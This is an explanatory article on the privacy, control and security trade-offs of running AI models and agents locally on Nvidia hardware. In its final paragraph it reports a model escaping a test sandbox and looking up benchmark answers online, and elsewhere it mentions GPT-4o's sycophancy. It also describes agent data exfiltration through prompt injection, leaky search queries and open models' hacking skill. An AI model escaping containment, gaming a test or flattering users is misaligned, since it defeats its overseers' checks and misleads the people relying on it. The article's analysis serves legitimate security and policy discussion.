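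The choice of model may also matter. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports 15 attempts to extract data through the OpenClaw agent. None succeeded when the agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and three succeeded when it used the open model Kimi-K2.5, including one that hid the data in ordinary web traffic. The samples are too small for a firm ranking, since three successes would all fall to Kimi about one time in nine even if the two models were equally vulnerable. But few of the small models that fit on a desktop have been through tests like this, and they should not be assumed to resist such attacks.

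The user can limit the damage by letting the agent read mail but not send it, and by keeping tax files out of the folders it can open. A sandbox can enforce both limits, but data could still leave through any network address the sandbox permits.

A local model that searches the web has to send its query off the device. Perplexity is a search company, so a search from Portable Computer may well go to its servers. Perplexity would then receive questions that the agent wrote after reading the user's documents, though not the documents themselves.

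*MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines what such questions reveal about a company's private files when an agent combines those files with web research. Queries that look harmless individually can reveal a secret together. For example, a hospital's agent working on a confidential contract might search for penalty clauses in scanner purchases, then for hospitals due to open in Ohio in 2028, and finally for signs that a certain manufacturer is insolvent. A company that sees all three searches could guess which hospital is worried about which supplier. Approving each query separately wouldn't help much, because none looks like a leak on its own. A privacy filter that checks for names and account numbers would also let them through.

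Han and Saikumar's figure of zero for the local model covers only what cloud models received. It leaves out the searches that local tools made, and 10 of the 60 tasks involved finding information from outside sources.

The network operator sees less than the search company. Encryption hides the content of a web page, but usually not the server's address or the timing of each visit. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) found that such traffic can reveal what a user asked and some of the user's personal traits. The study recorded traffic from three open-source agents, some of it generated with local models, and from OpenAI's research service. An agent may visit dozens of sites in a few minutes to answer one question, which leaves a more distinctive pattern than a person opening two or three. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the pattern from the internet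 provider, but the VPN company can see it.

Someone who needs both the web and private files can use them in separate steps. The agent first gathers general material, such as current tax rules, without access to the files. The user then disconnects the computer and lets the agent apply the rules to the documents. This takes more effort and prevents follow-up searches, but the agent can't include facts from the files in its searches because it hasn't read them yet.

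### Data that stays on the machine

Data that never leaves the device can still be stolen. A local agent may keep transcripts of its work, summaries of long jobs, a search index and login tokens for online accounts. Much of the private information once scattered across a thousand documents may now be in a few files. Disk encryption protects these files if someone steals the computer while it is switched off, but not against malicious software that runs while the owner is logged in, which can read whatever the owner can. OpenShell doesn't protect against such software either, because it confines only the agent and not the other programs on the computer.

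Cloud providers employ security teams, and many laptop owners don't install updates on time. Someone who moves confidential work from a well-run business service to a neglected laptop could have less privacy overall. However, an intruder at a provider may reach millions of people's chats, while a stolen laptop exposes one owner and that owner's clients.

Courts can demand local records too. According to Susskind, judges treat AI prompts and outputs like any other electronic records, and lawyers should tell clients to preserve their chat histories when a lawsuit is coming. In the OpenAI case, the company asked for the New York Times' records of its own AI use. The court refused, partly because the records weren't relevant to the central question and partly because the newspaper would have needed, by the court's estimate, more than 1,300 hours and over $1 million to review some 80,000 entries.

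Records from a locally run model are therefore still subject to legal demands, but the owner has to answer them, and so knows about them and can object, as the newspaper did. The ChatGPT users in the sample of 20 million had to rely on OpenAI to object for them, and OpenAI lost. An owner can also set the agent to delete its transcripts every week, unless the law requires keeping them.

### Nvidia's safety notice

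Nvidia is much more cautious in its guide to running the coding agent Pi inside OpenShell, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. The model runs on the owner's DGX Spark or DGX Station, and OpenShell enforces a policy, so the owner has both protections that Nvidia promotes. Nvidia still tells readers to use a fresh device or virtual machine "with no personal data, confidential information, or sensitive credentials". It also tells them never to connect real accounts and to create test accounts with few permissions instead. It warns that any material the agent can access "could be exposed, leaked, or stolen", and that outside content could take control of the agent.

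Six weeks later, Delgado promised "private, secure access" to agents on the user's own device. A person who followed the October notice exactly could not run the tax-form demonstration Perplexity gave in August, and neither the email user nor anyone with confidential files could use the agent for its main purpose.

The notice is only limited evidence of the privacy risk. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and in this one Nvidia asks readers to take responsibility for all third-party software. Nvidia calls the agent features in the guide experimental and rates the overall risk as medium. The notice also doesn't cover Portable Computer, which has its own sandbox and approval steps. Its wording is slightly inconsistent, since Nvidia rules out personal data and then advises readers to provide only the specific data they want the agent to access.

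Even so, the risks in the notice apply to agents generally, not just to Pi, and running the model locally removes none of them. The same guide advertises "private enterprise development", in which no data leaves the machine unless the policy allows it. That fairly describes a strict policy, but people who use agents for email and the web need policies that let data leave.

Delgado's promise of privacy is therefore reasonable if it means privacy from the company that made the model, but Nvidia's own advice doesn't support the promise of security for an agent with real files and accounts. A cautious owner can follow most of the notice without buying a second computer. For the tax files, the owner could set up a virtual machine with no network or connected accounts, copy in only the documents the job requires, and delete the virtual machine afterwards.

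## Does running AI locally give the user control?

Nvidia's second claim is that local AI puts users in control. Control over an AI system means being able to choose the model and its version, change it, keep it available at a stable price, limit what the agent can do, and inspect what it did. A company that hosts a model holds most of this control, which is how OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT users.

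### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it moved ChatGPT users to the new model whether they wanted it or not. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints that the change had broken some users' way of working and that a new automatic picker now chose the model for them. OpenAI then gave paying users back GPT-4o, which had come out in May 2024. In a notice published on 29 January, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas to a newer model.

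The same notice gave users 15 days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, on 13 February. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, according to Small (2026). OpenAI argued that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people. The company also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o. Critics said the model was dangerously sycophantic, agreeing with users regardless of the consequences, even during a mental health crisis.

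Software developers kept access for longer through OpenAI's API, which offers snapshots, dated versions of a model that should stay the same. The Chinese news article *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) reported that OpenAI would shut off the oldest GPT-4o snapshot on 23 October and leave the others running. Earlier that month, a campaigner known as BlueBeba had proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, without the training data or methods.

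OpenAI has since withdrawn other models. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and in November it set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of that model consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

With an open model, these users would already have what BlueBeba asked for. Anyone who has downloaded Qwen3.8 27B can keep running it after Alibaba has replaced it with a newer model. But this only protects people who chose an open model. Someone who misses GPT-4o can't run it on a DGX Spark, because OpenAI has never released that model's weights.

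### What the user controls and what the app maker controls

The control a user gains by running AI locally depends on the software as well as the machine. The table compares a typical cloud assistant, Perplexity's Portable Computer, and an open model in an open-source harness such as Pi.

| Part of control | Cloud assistant | Portable Computer | Open model in an open-source harness |
|---|---|---|---|
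| Choosing the model | From the provider's list | Two built-in models, or one the user connects | Any open model that fits in memory |
| Changing the model | Only as the provider allows | Possible for a model the user connects | Possible, within the licence |
| Ending access or raising the price | The provider | Perplexity, for the app | Nobody, in practice, for copies already downloaded |
| Limiting the agent | Mostly the provider | Perplexity, with the user's share in the OpenShell beta unknown | The user or an administrator |
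| Inspecting its actions | Whatever the provider shows | Whatever the app shows | Everything the harness records |

**Version.** A file of weights doesn't change by itself, and a user can confirm this by comparing its SHA-256 fingerprint with an earlier one. The agent may still behave differently over time, because it also depends on the harness. If Perplexity rewrites the system prompt or changes how the app summarises long jobs, the same model can produce different work. A user who needs identical results, for example to repeat an analysis for an auditor, has to keep the old version of the harness too.

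**Changes to the model.** Delgado writes that companies can fine-tune open models on local machines, which means training them further on their own examples. The usual method takes far more memory than running the model, because the computer must store each weight, the direction in which to adjust it, and several other numbers that steady the training. This commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 432 GB, more than three DGX Sparks have combined.

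Another method, low-rank adaptation, needs less computing power and does not change the original weights. For each large table of weights, it trains two thin tables and adds their product to the original. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns has 25 million weights. Two thin tables of 5,000 by 16 and 16 by 5,000 have 160,000 in total, less than 1 per cent as many, so one desktop can often train them. Delgado points new Linux users to guides for Unsloth and LLaMA Factory, two programs that support this method. Some cloud providers also let customers fine-tune a model, but they keep the result on their servers and can retire it along with the original model.

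**Availability and price.** Nobody can delete downloaded weights from the user's disk or charge more for them, although a licence may still restrict their use. But the Portable Computer app needs a subscription, which Perplexity could make more expensive or discontinue. *‘Comet Has Been Gutted’* (The AI Downside, August 2026) collected Reddit complaints from Perplexity subscribers that the company had removed models they relied on and moved functions of its Comet browser into an add-on that uses paid credits. The blog is anonymous, and a collection of complaints can't show how many customers minded. If Perplexity did the same to Portable Computer, an owner could still load the ordinary Qwen model into Pi, but would lose Perplexity's connectors and tuning.

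**Limits and records.** With OpenShell, whoever writes the policy sets the agent's limits, and on a work laptop that is usually the employer. An open-source harness can record every prompt, tool request and answer in full, whereas a cloud customer sees only the records the provider chooses to show. An agent that can write to the log folder could alter local records, so they should be kept outside its sandbox. The records show only what the agent did, and having the weights doesn't explain why the model chose one action over another.

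### Ubuntu and Omarchy on RTX Spark laptops

The operating system controls which programs can run, when updates arrive and what a user has to agree to before using the computer. RTX Spark laptops come with Windows 11, which some buyers object to, including the developer Josephine Pfeiffer. Her blog post *putting linux on my rtx spark laptop* (2026) describes installing Arch Linux on an ASUS ProArt P16 and publishing the setup and patches for others. The post appeared on 19 October, three days after the laptops went on sale and six weeks before Nvidia announced any Linux support for them. Linux kept up with Windows in a file-compression test, and both the operating system and Nvidia's software could use the same 116 gibibytes (about 125 GB) of memory.

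Nvidia's December announcement makes this easier for people who don't write their own patches. Canonical's Ubuntu is one of the most widely used versions of Linux. Omarchy is based on Arch Linux. Whittaker (2026) writes in *Omarchy 4.0.5 Released With Better NVIDIA Laptop Support* that it comes with applications and keyboard shortcuts already set up for developers who prefer to work mainly from the keyboard. The Ubuntu column in the table below is based on Rudra (2026), *Ubuntu Has an Image for RTX Spark Laptops*, and the Omarchy column is based on Delgado.

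| Maker | Laptops that Canonical lists for Ubuntu | Omarchy |
|---|---|---|
| ASUS | ProArt P14, ProArt P16 | Works |
| Dell | XPS 16 Creator Edition | Works |
| HP | OmniBook X 14, OmniBook Ultra 16 | Not yet |
| Lenovo | Pro 9n, Yoga 9n 2-in-1 | Not yet |
| MSI | Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | Not yet |
| Microsoft | None | Not yet |

Both lists omit Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, one of the laptops available at launch, and the compact desktops with the same chip. Nvidia promises Omarchy support for more makers "shortly" but has set no date for the end of the test phase (Langner, 2026, *NVIDIA RTX Spark*, in German).

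The main AI functions should work under Linux. Delgado suggests running models in llama.cpp or Ollama, making images in ComfyUI, setting up a coding agent, and fine-tuning. Delgado also suggests NemoClaw, Nvidia's package for running agents in OpenShell, so the Linux version's stricter controls are probably available on these laptops. It is less certain that Portable Computer will run on them, because Perplexity's published Linux requirements cover the DGX Spark and PCs with a large RTX card, but not RTX Spark laptops.

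The problems are with ordinary laptop functions. Sneddon (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops can now run Ubuntu (experimentally)*, reports that suspend is unreliable, so a closed laptop may not sleep or wake properly. Ubuntu also initially reserves half the memory for the graphics chip, which defeats much of the purpose of unified memory. On a 32 GB laptop, that half is 16 GB, less than the 20 GB file of Inkling 2 Mini. Users can run a script to enlarge the shared part. Games on Ubuntu need one program to translate instructions written for Intel and AMD processors and another to stand in for Windows, while games on Windows need only the first.

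Installing Ubuntu begins in Windows, where the owner installs firmware updates through Windows Update and, on ASUS machines, also through the maker's app. The owner then turns off device encryption, copies Ubuntu to a USB drive and installs it from there. Canonical advises backing up data, having the maker's recovery tool ready and leaving Windows installed. Anyone who wants a local agent for private files, such as tax forms, would need to set up encryption again before copying them onto the machine. Keeping Windows for firmware updates also means the owner still relies on Microsoft to some extent.

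Canonical says the image is for experiments, not production use. Linux is therefore mostly a future option for people whose work depends on the laptop, though people with a spare machine can already use it. A DGX Spark has run Linux from the start, so it is the safer choice for people who don't need a laptop.

### Dependence on Nvidia

Critics of local AI can argue that it only exchanges one dependence for another. A person who leaves OpenAI for a DGX Spark no longer relies on a model provider, but relies on Nvidia for the chip, its firmware and drivers, and CUDA. CUDA is Nvidia's system for writing programs that run on its graphics chips. Developers have used it for years, and programs written directly for it need changes before they can run on another company's chips.

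Switching from Windows to Linux doesn't remove this dependence. Canonical (2026) previewed CUDA support for Ubuntu 26.04 in March, and Pfeiffer's Arch Linux setup uses CUDA too. In its December press release, Nvidia also promotes "agent skills", instructions that teach an agent to use specialised tools such as the company's CUDA-X libraries. Nvidia claims that these skills make agents 60 per cent more accurate at their tasks. A company that builds its daily work around them would have to redo some of that work to move to AMD or Apple hardware.

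Licences can create dependence as well, as with Nvidia's own licence for Nemotron 3 Super and Meta's commercial limits on Muse Spark Open.

Nvidia has less immediate power over an owner than OpenAI has over a subscriber, however. OpenAI could end access to GPT-4o for every ChatGPT user on the same day, whereas a DGX Spark keeps running the models it already has if Nvidia stops updating it. The machine gradually becomes less useful and less secure, as new models require newer drivers and security holes go unrepaired. Nvidia guarantees system software updates for only two years, so this decline may begin sooner than a buyer expects. Nvidia has more power over people who want to expand. Anyone who planned to add a second DGX Spark in October found that Nvidia had raised its recommended price by 49 per cent.

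The best reply to the objection is that the models run on other hardware. A model's weights are numbers, so any chip with enough memory can do the calculations if someone has written software for it. llama.cpp runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. A Mac with 32 GB of memory can run Inkling 2 Mini, and Meta launched Muse Spark Open on two Mac Studios. Canonical has packaged Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Bolt for Ubuntu as a 22 GB download, and according to Sneddon it doesn't require an Nvidia graphics chip. An owner can therefore replace the machine and keep the model, which a cloud customer can't do with GPT-6.2.

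Open-source code gives users further protection. Nvidia released OpenShell under the Apache 2.0 licence, so others could keep developing a copy if the company abandoned it or took it in a direction they disliked. This is most useful to organisations with programmers, since few individuals could maintain such a program.

The reply is weaker for products than for models. Portable Computer on Linux and Windows requires Nvidia hardware. The clustering software is for DGX Sparks, and NVFP4, Nvidia's format for 4-bit weights, provides most of its speedup on Nvidia's newest chips. Faster software also tends to reach Nvidia hardware early because Nvidia helps write it. Buyers who want to be able to switch systems later can choose a harness that works on several systems and keep a copy of their model in a widely supported format. Strix Halo machines cost far less for the same amount of memory, so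 Nvidia has at least one serious competitor for these customers.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in local AI. A chip in a data centre can serve many people in turn, while a desktop machine often sits idle, so answering the same number of questions takes more chips if everyone owns a machine. Nvidia also earns money from cloud AI, since many cloud providers use its chips, but those providers can negotiate prices or design their own chips, which a person buying one laptop can't do.

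Nvidia's slogan at the conference was "own your own intelligence". Martindale discusses it alongside tighter American export controls and the fall in chip rental prices in Asia. Cheaper rental makes the cloud more attractive, so a company that sells desktop machines has a reason to promote ownership rather than price. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, and Nvidia had been developing these machines long before rental prices fell. That motive wouldn't make the claim false, because an owner can keep an open model regardless of what Nvidia gains from the sale.

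### What the provider can no longer do

OpenAI's power to withdraw GPT-4o against its fans' wishes can also protect people, because a provider that believes its model is harming users can withdraw it everywhere at once. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights in 2024, it could not have withdrawn the model everywhere, and the people most attached to it, including some who were unwell, could have kept using it indefinitely.

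Providers also watch for deliberate misuse. After analysing how attackers use generally available models, Anthropic updated the classifiers in its Claude models to detect the most dangerous users, and extended its monitoring to more signs of risky behaviour. A provider that detects an attacker can refuse requests or close the account, but not when the model runs on the attacker's own machine. As Baptista (2026) writes in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, a developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once copies of the weights are widespread.

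Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, linked this concern to real attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives the details. On 24 November the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses that security testers originally built to find weaknesses with the owner's permission. The best known is currently Artex, which the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using. The NCSC says these attacks cost little largely because of such frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

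That sentence names two sources of models, but the agency gives no figures for how often attackers use each. Resellers sell access to hosted models, so some attackers are getting past the providers' controls instead of avoiding them by using open models. The NCSC also found that the weaknesses under attack are not new, and that the tools don't let a typical attacker do anything that was previously out of reach. The tools do make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. For now, these attacks are noisy and easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. Its statement supports the view that open models make attacks cheaper, but it doesn't show that keeping models closed would have stopped the rise.

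### Removing dangerous skills before release

A developer can't correct an open model after release, so its best opportunity to act is during training. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training text and from the exercises used in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept general coding material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models have to exploit real software flaws.

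| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts made the released model fail about twice as often as the uncut one, but they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general skill with code. A model that understands a program well enough to repair a flaw has much of what it needs to exploit one. People who download the weights can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

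Moonshot said it wanted to avoid advancing what the most capable models can do in cyberattacks. According to its own figures, the released version is behind DeepSeek's open model, while the uncut version would have been ahead. But one company can achieve little alone, because an attacker can download the DeepSeek model instead.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for most people to run at home. Its nearly 3 trillion parameters would take up about 1,500 GB at 4 bits, more than the 1,024 GB of memory in eight DGX Sparks. Most people who want to misuse it would have to rent servers from a company that could cut them off. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash may be small enough to run at home. An earlier model in the Flash series has 284 billion parameters and runs on two DGX Sparks. If V4.1-Flash is a similar size, someone could run, at home, one of the strongest open models for hacking, and no hosting company could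 intervene.

### The case for open access

Defenders can use the same models. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. For example, a hospital could search its twenty-year-old booking program for flaws without sending the code to a foreign company. A hosted model may be better at finding flaws, but its provider might refuse the request because a defender's search for weaknesses looks much like an attacker's.

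Openness also lets outsiders study a model's faults and protects users from having it withdrawn, as happened to GPT-4o's users. But in 2026 Lawfare described open models as extremely useful for various tasks in a cyberattack. Its example was Kimi 2.5, which an independent evaluation found competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Keeping new models closed would slow attackers' progress, but restricting one country's or one company's models would not remove those already in circulation.

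It is uncertain whether defenders gain as much as attackers. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC who co-wrote its post, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker needs only one weakness, which a defender has to find first and then repair without breaking anything. Open models can help defenders only if organisations use them, and many still neglect basic precautions.

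The case for local control also depends on the model's size. It seems strong for models that fit on an ordinary laptop, which are well behind the strongest open ones, but it is harder to make for models that can exploit most of the flaws in a test like Moonshot's. Some governments are considering rules for such abilities. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that use AI to find flaws, but an export ban wouldn't affect weights that people abroad have already downloaded.

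OpenShell doesn't solve this problem because Nvidia designed it to protect the owner from the agent. Even in that role, the sandbox has to withstand increasingly capable models. Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The owner also writes OpenShell's policy, so an owner who wants to attack a company's servers can add the servers' address to the list of permitted endpoints and still have the policy protect their own files. They can also run the agent without OpenShell.
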